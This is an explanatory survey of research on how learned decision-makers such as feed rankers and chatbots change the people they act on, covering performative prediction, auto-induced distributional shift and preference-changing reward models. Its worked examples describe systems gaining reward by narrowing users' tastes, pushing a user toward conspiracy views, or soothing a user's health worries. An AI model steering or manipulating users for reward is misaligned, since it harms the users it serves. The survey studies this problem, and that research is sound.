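# Long-run side effects of learned decision-makers, and rewards that track societal values

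## How a learned decision-maker changes what it acts on

A learned decision-maker is a computer system that chooses its actions by a rule learned from data rather than written by a programmer. Such systems rank posts in social media feeds, score loan applications and write chatbot replies. Their decisions also change the people and conditions they act on. A feed can change what its readers like, a lender's approvals change who has a credit history, and a chatbot's praise can change how a user judges a plan. *Steering* means any such change, intended or not. Often nobody asked for the change and nobody measures it, and it can build up long after pre-launch testing. Research on the problem comes from computer science, economics and control engineering. Much of it concerns ways to make the number a system maximises track something a society values, chiefly fairness between groups and safety.

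### Policy, reward, proxy and horizon

A feed ranker is a program that decides which item a user sees next. Each time the user opens the app, the ranker picks an item based on a record of past clicks and skips. The rule it follows to make that choice is its policy. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical video app whose policy a person could write by hand: show recent videos on whichever topic the user most often watches to the end. This policy has obvious faults, since the user may tire of the topic and the app never finds out what else the user might have liked.

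Reinforcement learning replaces the handwritten rule with a learned policy, a function from viewing history to next video. The designer chooses only the policy's general form and a reward, the number the algorithm is trained to maximize, which in the video app might be minutes watched. The algorithm then recommends videos, records the minutes watched and adjusts the policy, mostly repeating what has worked and occasionally trying something else.

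The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the situations the system can face), a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that state s′ follows when the system takes action a in state s. "Markov" means the present state is assumed to contain everything from the past that matters for what comes next. A car's position and velocity come close to meeting this assumption, but it is rough for a reader's click history, which leaves out mood, friends and most of the day. The model allows for steering because s′ depends on a. If the state includes the user's tastes, the system's choice of item also affects which tastes the user is likely to have next.

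Clicks are a proxy, a measurable quantity used as the reward in place of what the designers care about, such as satisfaction. X, formerly Twitter, has published its ranking code, which gives a rare view of how proxies are used. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) explains that a model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, such as a like, reply or repost, and scores the post by a weighted sum of these probabilities. No term in the sum measures satisfaction directly. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that in the March 2023 code, replies had a weight of 13.5 and likes 0.5, so a 1% chance of a reply added as much to the score as a 27% chance of a like. In August 2026, X published weights that reduced the value for replies to 5.0. The January 2026 version predicts 15 actions, including clicks, and gives negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports,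 according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026).

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, trace the gap to platforms' shared assumption that what users do reveals what they want. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the fact that many users seem to regret the time they spend on these platforms. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, go further, writing that platforms which maximised click-through addicted many users and lowered their wellbeing, though they assert this in a research agenda without measuring it. They connect the problem to Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

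The horizon is the number of future steps that count towards the reward. With a horizon of H steps, training maximises r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H. Many systems discount instead, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ for some γ below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. Neither a short nor a long horizon is better in general. In an example from Gilbert and colleagues, a self-driving car with too short a horizon may learn to slam on the brakes just before each stop sign, while one with too long a horizon may drive far below the speed limit to save fuel. In 2022, they described the large social media platforms as having very short horizons. Engineers have since been lengthening them. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a recommender whose reward comes from what users do after a recommendation, and reports live tests in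 which engagement and retention both rose.

### Acting, predicting and three kinds of feedback

Predicting how long someone will watch a video does not change the video or the viewer. A ranker, however, uses the prediction to choose which videos the viewer sees. It therefore partly creates its own training data, since the next round of training learns from the viewer's reactions to those videos. Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback between a system and its surroundings, all of which can be illustrated with a thermostat.

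An ordinary thermostat is an example of control feedback. It reads the temperature and switches the furnace on or off, which changes the temperature it reads next. The rule for switching stays the same. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the language model plays the thermostat's role in a chatbot, since it maps the text so far to the next piece of text.

In behavioural feedback, a system changes its decision rule based on past data. A smart thermostat, for example, analyses past readings and adopts a more aggressive heating scheme in winter. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) examines a campaign in which a video platform temporarily raised the scores of certain reminder videos late at night. If the recommender's next update learns from users' responses to those videos, the feed can remain different after the boost ends. Behavioural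 feedback also makes it hard to assign responsibility. Gilbert and colleagues ask who is responsible when a person starts watching violent extremist videos and the system learns from this to offer little else.

Exogenous feedback occurs when a system changes things that its designer left outside the model. People in the warmer house dress differently, and their other appliances may use more electricity. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives the example of a news recommender that maximises clicks, which may lead editors to write attention-grabbing headlines. The designer had treated the supply of articles as fixed, so the reward has no term for the harm these headlines do, and they become new data for the recommender.

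Behavioural and exogenous feedback can occur without reinforcement learning. A company gets both if it regularly retrains a click predictor on fresh data and ranks by its output. Researchers call a prediction performative when deploying it changes the data later used to judge it.

In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) describe a loop in which what users engage with affects what their feed shows, which affects what they think, which affects what they engage with. The algorithm determines only the first link; the others depend on human psychology and society. Their review of the evidence found some support for every link, though the effects were often small or dependent on context, but no study of real users that had consistently measured the whole loop. They expected any such loop to level off eventually, if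 only because people have limited time and also hear from friends and family.

### Auto-induced distributional shift

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the general phenomenon in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A distributional shift is a change over time in the data a system meets. It is auto-induced when the algorithm's own behaviour causes it. If a crash predictor learned from summer data, snowy roads are a distributional shift, but not an auto-induced one. A news ranker can cause an auto-induced shift by changing who reads, for instance if inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. It can also change what a given reader clicks on, because exposure to a false story can make the story seem more credible.

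Such shifts may be welcome. Krueger and colleagues compare an alarm that warns drivers of an imminent collision with a news ranker scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The alarm changes its own data when the driver brakes and the predicted crash does not happen. This serves the designer's goal of fewer collisions, although grading the alarm only on the accuracy of its forecasts would penalize it for every crash it prevented. The news ranker can improve its score by predicting its readers better or by making them easier to predict, and the score alone doesn't show which happened. Its designer wanted better predictions of the interests readers already had, so changing those interests defeats the purpose.

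### When steering pays: an example

Suppose a user with broad tastes clicks on 60% of the items in a varied feed, and the ranker's reward is one point per click (these figures are invented). If the ranker instead shows items on only one subject, the user clicks on 40% of them at first. After five rounds the user's tastes have narrowed, and from then on the user clicks on 90%.

Over H rounds, the varied feed gets 0.6H clicks on average. Steering gets 5 × 0.4 = 2 clicks in the first five rounds and 0.9 × (H − 5) after that, for a total of 0.9H − 2.5. Steering therefore gets more clicks in total when 0.3H > 2.5, so when H is at least 9.

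| Horizon H (rounds) | Varied feed, 0.6H | Steering, 0.9H − 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 15.5 |
| 100 | 60.0 | 87.5 |

The five narrow rounds lose one click in total, and every later round gains 0.3. A ranker with a horizon of one round compares 0.6 with 0.4 and keeps the feed varied. With a horizon of nine rounds, the best policy is to narrow the user's tastes, although the designers still reward only clicks, at one point each. With discounting and no fixed end, narrowing gives more reward when 0.3γ⁵ exceeds 0.2(1 − γ⁵), which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.83.

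Real tastes may well differ in how many clicks they yield. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) mentions that a platform may hold more content for some tastes than for others, and that strong tastes may produce more engagement than mild ones. The example also makes a less safe assumption, that training finds the steering policy. A learner that tries narrow content at random one time in ten will produce five narrow rounds in a row about once in 100,000 attempts, and must then credit the later clicks to those rounds. On a platform with tens of millions of users, though, such runs would occur hundreds of times.

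### Change, incentive and harm

Whether a system changes people, whether its reward favours changing them, and whether the change is bad are separate questions. Evidence on one does little to answer the others.

A ranker can change a user's tastes without an incentive to do so. Suppose the narrow content had drawn 61% of clicks from the start. A ranker with a horizon of one round would then have shown it to win the next click, and the user's tastes would still have narrowed. Carroll and colleagues hold that any recommender policy, even a short-sighted one, will influence preferences to some degree. A long horizon adds a steering incentive, a situation in which changing the user raises the reward.

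A system does not necessarily act on an incentive. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, list reasons why it might not, including limited data, too little training and a search that settles on a mediocre policy. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would raise performance, *revealed* if the learner would pick it up given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner does it. They built very small test tasks to observe the difference.

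Harm is the hardest of the three to identify. Click counts don't measure it, because in the example clicks rise by half while the user's tastes shrink. Departures from a person's starting preferences aren't always harmful either, since people change anyway and some changes are improvements, such as a news reader becoming better informed. Several researchers therefore compare the outcome with what would have happened had the system done nothing, which is called the inaction baseline. This baseline has to be estimated, and the right comparison may depend on the setting. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests that for an educational system the proper comparison may be a human tutor. It treats preference change as natural and focuses its concern on shifts that are large or fast, that come mainly from the system, and especially that leave the person worse off.

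### Removing the incentive or rewarding the outcome

Some proposals try to remove the incentive to steer. Designers can shorten the horizon, restrict what the system may do, subtract a penalty for influence, or train the system as though its outputs had no effect on the user. This appeals to Krueger and colleagues because it discourages whole classes of strategy without anyone having to list them in advance. Removing the incentive does not stop incidental steering, as the 61% case shows. Applied carelessly, it would also spoil systems that are meant to change something, such as the collision alarm.

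Other proposals reward the outcome itself, such as satisfaction over a year instead of clicks today, or fair access to credit in the population that results from the lending decisions. These outcomes are hard to measure. Krueger and colleagues consider it intractable to put a value on every possible side effect, and if human feedback supplies the values, a system can earn better feedback by changing the people who give it. Hendrycks and colleagues add that short-term and long-term wellbeing often move in opposite directions. Training for wellbeing then has to run over long periods, which leaves fewer chances to test a system and correct it. The two approaches are also in tension, because a reward for long-run outcomes needs a long horizon, and the long horizon let the system in the example gain reward by steering.

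### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can prove that a steering incentive exists under stated assumptions, but not how closely a real population fits them. Simulations let researchers change one condition at a time and run the model again. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 studies in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* and warn that simulations rest on heavy assumptions and are poor at revealing unexpected effects. Experiments on trained learners show whether an algorithm acts on an incentive that researchers built into its task, but not whether deployed systems face the same incentive. Experiments that randomly assign people to feeds or chatbots can establish cause, but the comparison group is never fully isolated, since its members still react to what the treated users post and choose. Records of deployed systems cover real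 users at full scale, but they seldom separate the algorithm's effect from the users' own choices, and the companies that hold the data are reluctant to share them. Some outside auditors instead use automated accounts, which can show how a feed responds to a given pattern of clicks. Stray and colleagues caution that these accounts may have more rigid habits than people and can greatly overstate how much extreme content a real person would see.

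## Theory: populations that react to a deployed policy

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did, and so change the outcome. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered in 1954 that a published forecast can still come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) summarize the core of the argument in their survey *Performative Prediction*. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, a forecast of 0 cannot be too high and a forecast of 1 cannot be too low. So if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, some forecast must be exactly right.

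A model can be right in this sense without being useful. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, compare two hospital models. One predicts death, and a high score can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, after which the patient dies as predicted. The other predicts readmission, and a high score triggers follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital. The mortality model therefore appears accurate and the readmission model inaccurate, even though only the readmission model helped patients.

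### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in the original paper *Performative Prediction*, carried the idea into machine learning. A model here is a rule with adjustable parameters θ that turns facts about people into forecasts, on which someone then acts. D(θ) is the distribution of data (people's features and outcomes) that appears once the model is in use. A loss ℓ(z; θ) scores the model's error on a data point z, and training makes it small where a reward would be made large. The *performative risk* is the average loss on the data the model itself induces:

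PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

A model's parameters affect its expected loss both through its forecasts and through how people react to those forecasts. Standard machine learning leaves out this second effect by treating the data as fixed.

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that the first model induces. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, where each model is evaluated on the data it would itself induce. An example with invented figures, adapted from a coin-flip problem in Perdomo and colleagues' paper, shows the difference. A site forecasts the chance that sports fans will click a video, and places the video more prominently when the forecast is higher. At a forecast of 50%, 70% of fans click, and each ten-point increase in the forecast raises the click rate by two points. The team retrains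 and forecasts 70%, and 74% click. The next forecast is 74%, which raises clicks to 74.8%. With repeated retraining, the forecast approaches 75%, where it matches the click rate.

That 75% is the stable forecast. With squared error as the loss, the optimal forecast is about 83%. Only 77% of fans then click, so the forecast is too high, but a 77% click rate is easier to predict than a 75% one because it is further from 50%. The performative risk falls slightly, from 0.1875 to 0.1833.

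### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model when people's reaction to the model is mild compared with the curvature of the loss. They call the reaction ε-sensitive if moving the parameters by a distance of 1 never moves the data by more than ε, so similar models lead to similar populations. They measure how far the data moves with the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.

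The other two conditions concern the loss. It is γ-strongly convex if, as a function of the parameters, it curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least γ, so any given data have one best model. The loss is β-smooth if its slope changes by at most β when the data or the parameters move by 1, so a small change in the population cannot change the best model much. If ε is below γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the video example, β equals γ and ε is 0.2, so each round removes four-fifths of the remaining distance.

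Retraining can fail if any one of these conditions does not hold. With a linear loss, which is convex but has no curvature, the parameter can bounce between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the population reacts. If the reaction jumps, there may be no stable forecast. Suppose a school helps a group of pupils whenever it forecasts that fewer than half will graduate. All of them graduate with help, and none do without it. A forecast of 0 brings help and everyone graduates, so the retrained forecast is 1. The school then gives no help, nobody graduates, and the next forecast is 0.

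Real policies often have such cutoffs. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite data from public schools in Wisconsin, where the graduation rate jumps at the score below which pupils get extra help. They avoid the problem by choosing at random among several models. They start from *no-regret* algorithms, whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, whatever data arrive. If a firm runs one for T rounds and then picks at random among the T models it deployed, the mixture is stable up to an error that shrinks as T grows. The proof needs no assumption about how people respond, because low regret already means that no fixed model would have done much better on the data the deployed models produced, which is what stability requires of a mixture. In the school example, retraining on all past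 data instead of only the latest round makes the forecasts approach 1/2, which is also the optimum.

The result depends on the loss. A companion paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), gives a non-convex loss for which every mixture misses stability by at least 1/4. The losses of deep neural networks are not convex in their parameters, so the guarantee does not directly apply to most large feed rankers.

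Farina and Perdomo offer their theorem as an explanation of why common training methods do not produce runaway feedback loops. This is reassuring about the model, which stops changing because there is no reason to update it, but the theorem does not establish what condition the population is in by then.

### A forecast that makes people more predictable

Suppose a firm publishes a forecast t, between 0 and 1, of some outcome for its customers. The outcome averages 0 whatever the forecast, but its variance is (1 − t)², so a higher forecast makes customers' outcomes more alike. The forecast's average squared error is the variance plus the squared bias, t², for a total of (1 − t)² + t².

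| Forecast t | Variance, (1 − t)² | Squared bias, t² | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Retraining takes the latest data as given, and the best forecast for data with a mean of 0 is 0. Retraining therefore moves the forecast to t = 0 from any starting point and keeps it there, with a loss of 1. The optimum is t = 1/2, where the derivative of the risk, −2(1 − t) + 2t, is zero and the loss is 1/2. The firm forecasts 1/2 even though it knows that the outcome averages 0, because the bias adds less to the loss than making customers easier to predict removes.

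Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split such a change into learning, which means fitting current data better, and steering, which means changing the population that produces the data. On the data produced by t = 0, a forecast of 1/2 has a loss of 1.25, so the learning part of the move raises the loss by 0.25. The steering part, the change in customers, then lowers it by 0.75. The loss doesn't measure whether customers gain or lose by becoming more alike.

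A firm that only retrains still influences the outcomes it predicts, even though it does not optimise that influence. In the video example, the stable forecast raises the click rate to 75%, from 70% when the forecast was 50%. The team cannot see this effect in its data, because the forecast and the outcome agree perfectly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

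Stability also doesn't ensure a low loss. In the table, the stable forecast ties for the highest possible loss. If the outcomes are normally distributed, the example still meets all the conditions for convergence, with ε at about 0.8 and γ/β at 1. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal points lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound is useful when people react weakly. But if the outcome here is either 1 − t or −(1 − t) with equal chance, the bound is 4, which is uninformative because t only ranges from 0 to 1. Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data and whose forecasts no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. In the worst case, even these predictors can have the highest possible performative risk.

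### Policies that change rewards and transitions

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the probabilities that an action moves a user from one state to another are fixed. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) lets both these probabilities and the rewards depend on the deployed policy π, denoting them P_π and r_π. For instance, users who have worked out how a ranker behaves may react differently to the same video. A stable policy earns the most reward possible in the environment it induces, while an optimal policy earns the most when each policy is evaluated in the environment it induces.

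These can differ even with one state and two actions, a and b. Suppose that when the policy plays a with probability θ, a gives reward 1/2 − εθ and b gives 1/2 + εθ. Always playing b is stable, because both actions then give 1/2 and switching gains nothing. But setting θ to 1/4 raises the average reward to 1/2 + ε/8, because occasionally playing a increases b's reward. A learner that treats current rewards as fixed has no reason to try this, since a never gives more reward than b.

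Mandal and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable policy if a large enough penalty, or regulariser, discourages the policy from concentrating on a few states and actions. The penalty weight their proof requires grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is now the discount factor and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that count. Doubling this horizon multiplies the required weight by 16. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of only 0.001, the proof requires a weight of nearly 200,000, although total discounted reward cannot exceed 10 if the reward per step is at most 1. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, retraining may well converge with a much smaller penalty. The proof still gives little assurance about long horizons. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the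 convergence result to problems with very many states.

People also tend to react slowly. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) modelled this by assuming that a share α of each round's data reflects the current model and the rest carries over from the round before. If α is 0.1, a one-round trial shows a tenth of the eventual change and a ten-round trial shows about 65%. A short test of a new ranking rule could therefore miss most of the rule's eventual effect. Rank and colleagues (2024) allowed for similar delays in reinforcement learning and proposed a form of delayed retraining that reaches a stable policy faster.

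Until recently, all of this work on reinforcement learning aimed at stable policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, October 2025) gave the first algorithm that provably reaches the optimal policy in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps. The algorithm tries slightly altered policies, compares the rewards they earn after the environment has reacted, and moves towards those that earned more. It therefore accounts for the policy's own influence on rewards. The guarantee requires that the environment react smoothly, that the policy visit every state often, and that a bonus for random choice outweigh the environment's sensitivity. If these conditions hold and the reward is a proxy such as clicks, the algorithm will find any way of steering users that raises clicks.

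*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, September 2026) shows that random mixtures remove the need for smoothness here too, but only for a weak kind of stability. A mixture is locally stable if no small adjustment would improve it in the environments it induces, and Mandal's algorithm achieves this with no assumption about the environment. Global stability requires that no alternative policy would do better. The two can differ because the local test weights each state by how often the deployed policies visit it. If the route to a large reward runs through states they seldom reach, missing that reward barely affects the local test. Mandal constructed a case in which local stability is perfect but every mixture falls short of global stability by a fixed amount. When the algorithm learns only from the paths its own policies take, some shortfall is unavoidable,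 and it grows with how far the policy can shift the transitions.

### Performative power

How much steering matters in practice depends on who does it. A traffic forecast changes traffic much more when it comes from a service with millions of drivers than when it comes from a small rival. *Performative Power* (Hardt et al., 2022) defines a measure of this influence for a given set of users and a set of actions a firm could take, such as changes to its ranking algorithm. Each action's effect is the expected distance between a user's current data and what that data would have been had the firm taken the action, averaged over all users in the set. The firm's performative power is the largest of these averages.

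A firm's performative power limits how much it can gain by steering the population. Under regularity conditions, the gap in performative risk between a model fitted to existing data and the optimal model is at most a constant times the firm's power. A firm with no power therefore gains nothing from steering and can only learn from existing data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken it to a price taker in economics, a seller too small to affect the market price. In a simple model of competition, a monopoly has the most power, personalised predictions increase a firm's power, and competition between two firms with interchangeable services reduces it to zero. Social networks and search engines are seldom interchangeable, so this last result probably has little relevance to them.

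People outside the firm can use the measure because estimating the effect of any one action gives a lower bound on it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange search results and found that moving the first result down could reduce its clicks by as much as 66%. They then considered a price-comparison site that gets 80% of its incoming visits from Google Search, 70% of them while it ranks first or second. Taking 80% of the 66% as a cautious average effect, they multiplied 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 and concluded that Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic. The shares of visits are assumptions, though the 80% share from Google Search is close to a figure in a European Commission decision.

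The calculation also assumes that one user's clicks do not affect another's. This is reasonable for search results over a short period but much less so for a social feed over a year. Power here means the firm's capacity to change what people do or believe, in any direction, whether or not the firm uses it. The result depends on which outcomes the investigator tracks, since a firm might have great power over clicks but little over beliefs.

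### Learning the reaction by deploying

All of these definitions depend on D(θ), people's reaction to each possible model, which the firm generally knows only for models it has deployed. The firm can check that a deployed model is stable by retraining on its current data and seeing whether the model changes. To check that the model is optimal, it would need to know how every other model would perform after people had reacted to it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, note that finding the optimum generally requires exploring the whole of D(θ), even when it is smooth. In the video example, a team at the stable 75% has no data suggesting that forecasting 83% would reduce its error.

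Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe several ways for a firm to explore less. If the firm knows a limit on how strongly people react to changes in the model, it can use data from one deployment to bound the risk of similar models and rule out bad ones without deploying them. Someone first has to establish that limit. The number of deployments needed also rises steeply with the number of parameters. With ten effective dimensions, the bound on average excess loss shrinks with the twelfth root of the number of deployments, so halving the bound takes 4,096 times as many.

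An analyst can also use past records to estimate how forecasts affect outcomes, by treating each earlier forecast as one more input. This works if the forecasts contained some randomness or came in a few discrete grades. If each forecast was a smooth, deterministic function of the features, people with the same features always received the same forecast, and the analyst may be unable to separate the effect of the forecast from that of the features. A firm that wants to measure its own influence therefore has reason to randomise its forecasts slightly and record them.

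A firm can also assume a model of how people will react. Even a wrong model can beat searching without one when data are scarce, though the error it introduces never goes away. A common assumption is that everyone is fully rational and changes their features whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. This assumption is fragile, because stable points can cease to exist if some people don't behave strategically. The decision rules that are optimal under it also burden the people being judged more than rules derived from a broad range of other assumptions.

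Trials on part of a population can also mislead, because the people in them may react to a model differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, February 2026) analyses this problem. Suppose a navigation company tests a routing model on some drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers behave as the model predicts, which makes it look accurate, while the wider population does the opposite. The paper derives limits on the resulting error that depend partly on the share of test drivers who changed route. The more the predictions change behaviour, the weaker the guarantee about what the company has learned. The paper illustrates this trade-off with German employment records from 1975 to 2017, for a system that assigns job seekers to training when it predicts long unemployment. Assigning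 more people to training changes more lives but widens the possible gap between the model's error in the trial and its error afterwards. The actual errors could be much smaller than these worst-case limits, and retraining on the altered sample can tighten the limits.

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) observes that the original framework has no case in which the firm deploys nothing. Even full knowledge of D(θ) would therefore let us compare one model's influence with another's, but not define the effect of having a model at all, which the inaction baseline is meant to capture.

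Learning by deployment also assumes that a trial can be undone. In the basic theory, a model always induces the same data regardless of which models were deployed before it, so a firm could try a hundred models, return to the first, and get the same data as before. This is plausible for drivers sent on a detour, who can return to their usual road the next day, but a reader whose tastes changed during a trial may not change back when it ends.

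## Theory: people whose preferences the system can change

Performative prediction scores every model with the same loss, whatever the model does to people. This is reasonable for traffic, because a driver sent on a detour still wants to get home quickly. A system that changes what its users want also changes how they would rate it, so its designers have to decide whether to use the ratings users would give before the change or after it.

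In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If training rewarded the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though the outcome might have horrified her when she made the first request.

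### Dynamic-reward decision processes

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. The *dynamic-reward* version that Carroll and colleagues define adds a variable θ for a person's state of mind (not a model's parameters), which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges events. Each action can change both the state of the world, s, and the person's state of mind, with probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). Each state of mind has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same step can score well under one θ and badly under another.

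In practice, R_θ is whatever a good method of learning rewards would infer from a person in state of mind θ. Current methods do not separate changes of preference from hunger, passing moods or false beliefs, so any of these may register as a change of preferences. Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers will ever recover a single underlying "true" reward function, because they would need either an exact model of human error or feedback from someone who makes no errors.

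A designer could instead keep the ordinary model and treat the user's tastes as part of the state. That captures how tastes change but doesn't settle who should judge each step. A designer who scores each step by the rating the user would give at that moment has already chosen one of several answers.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his original views. His rating of each action depends on his state of mind:

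| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose each step's reward is Bob's rating at the time. The first push gets −100 and each later one gets 100, so pushing at every step over a horizon of H steps gives 100(H − 1) − 100 = 100H − 200. Leaving Bob alone gives 10H. At a horizon of 2, leaving him alone gives 20 and pushing gives 0. At a horizon of 3, pushing gives 100 and leaving him alone gives 30, and the gap grows by 90 with each further step.

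The original Bob wants the system never to show him this content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob wants the system always to show it. Carroll and colleagues call such a case *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no policy is best under every state of mind the system could bring about.

Most people would probably side with the original Bob. But the same four numbers also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would side with the energised Diana, or at least hesitate. Any rule that uses only the ratings and transition probabilities must treat Bob and Diana alike. Carroll and colleagues accept in principle that the model should include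 whatever makes the two cases different, but they think designers will rarely manage to elicit everything that matters.

### Defining influence

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against an inaction baseline, a policy π_noop that always does nothing. Under this policy, the sequence of the person's states of mind θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} has some probability distribution. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person.

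This definition is broader than the steering incentive discussed so far because it includes side effects. A short-sighted ranker that narrows users' tastes only because narrow content gets the next click has no steering incentive, but under this definition its objective still creates an incentive for influence. Carroll and colleagues prefer the broad definition because they don't assume that accidental changes are harmless.

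### Three effects of the horizon

Researchers have disagreed about whether a short horizon makes a system safer. Carroll and colleagues trace this to three separate effects.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing a user's mind takes 20 steps, a system can do it within a 20-step training episode but not within a 10-step one. Influence that takes 10 steps or fewer is possible in both.

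It also makes influence more worthwhile, because there is more time to recover the initial cost, as with Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person with two possible states of mind, θ_A at the start and θ_B after influence, who can't return to θ_A. The model must be finite and have no randomness in its transitions. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average reward per step over an endless run of policy π starting from s and θ, with each step rated by the person at the time. Their Theorem 1 says that if some policy π satisfies

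r̄(π, s_B, θ_B) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_A) > ε,

where s₀ is the starting state, s_B is the state just after the influence, π′ ranges over policies that never cause it, and ε is positive, then influence is optimal at every sufficiently long horizon. The proof rests on the fact that reaching θ_B has a fixed cost, while the gain afterwards grows by about ε or more per step. Even a tiny permanent gain is enough. If Bob could never return to his original views, the condition would hold easily, with 100 per step after conversion and 10 without it. The theorem doesn't say how long the horizon must be, or whether training would find the policy.

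The third effect discourages influence, because a longer horizon takes later losses into account. Clickbait gets more engagement than honest news at first, but it disillusions readers, who then engage less. A recommender with a one-step horizon therefore chooses clickbait, while one with a longer horizon mostly avoids it. YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason. If the interaction has a known end, the best plan under real-time ratings is to show honest news until the last step and then show clickbait, because there are no later clicks to lose.

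These effects can combine. In one example, a person left alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person takes two steps, each with a reward of −10, and then yields rewards of 9, 8, 7 and so on.

| Horizon | Total without influence | Total with influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influence is optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15. Carroll and colleagues also construct an admittedly contrived case in which it is optimal at every odd horizon and no even one.

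A real platform can influence people in many ways, each worthwhile over its own range of horizons. Lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait might make it worthwhile to build compulsive habits, and shortening it again would bring the clickbait back. Some platforms may have a safe horizon in between, but there is no guarantee of one.

A system's effective horizon can also be longer than its design suggests. Suppose a ranker does no planning and picks whichever video has the highest predicted watch time for the rest of the session. The company deploys it, retrains the predictions on the new sessions and repeats. This amounts to policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning procedure that alternates between estimating the long-run value of each choice under the current policy and switching to the choices with the highest estimates. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the estimates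 are accurate enough, the ranker converges to the policy that reinforcement learning over whole sessions would have found. Shifting audiences and extra filtering steps may prevent this in practice. Still, a designer who wants a short horizon has to check how much time the metric covers.

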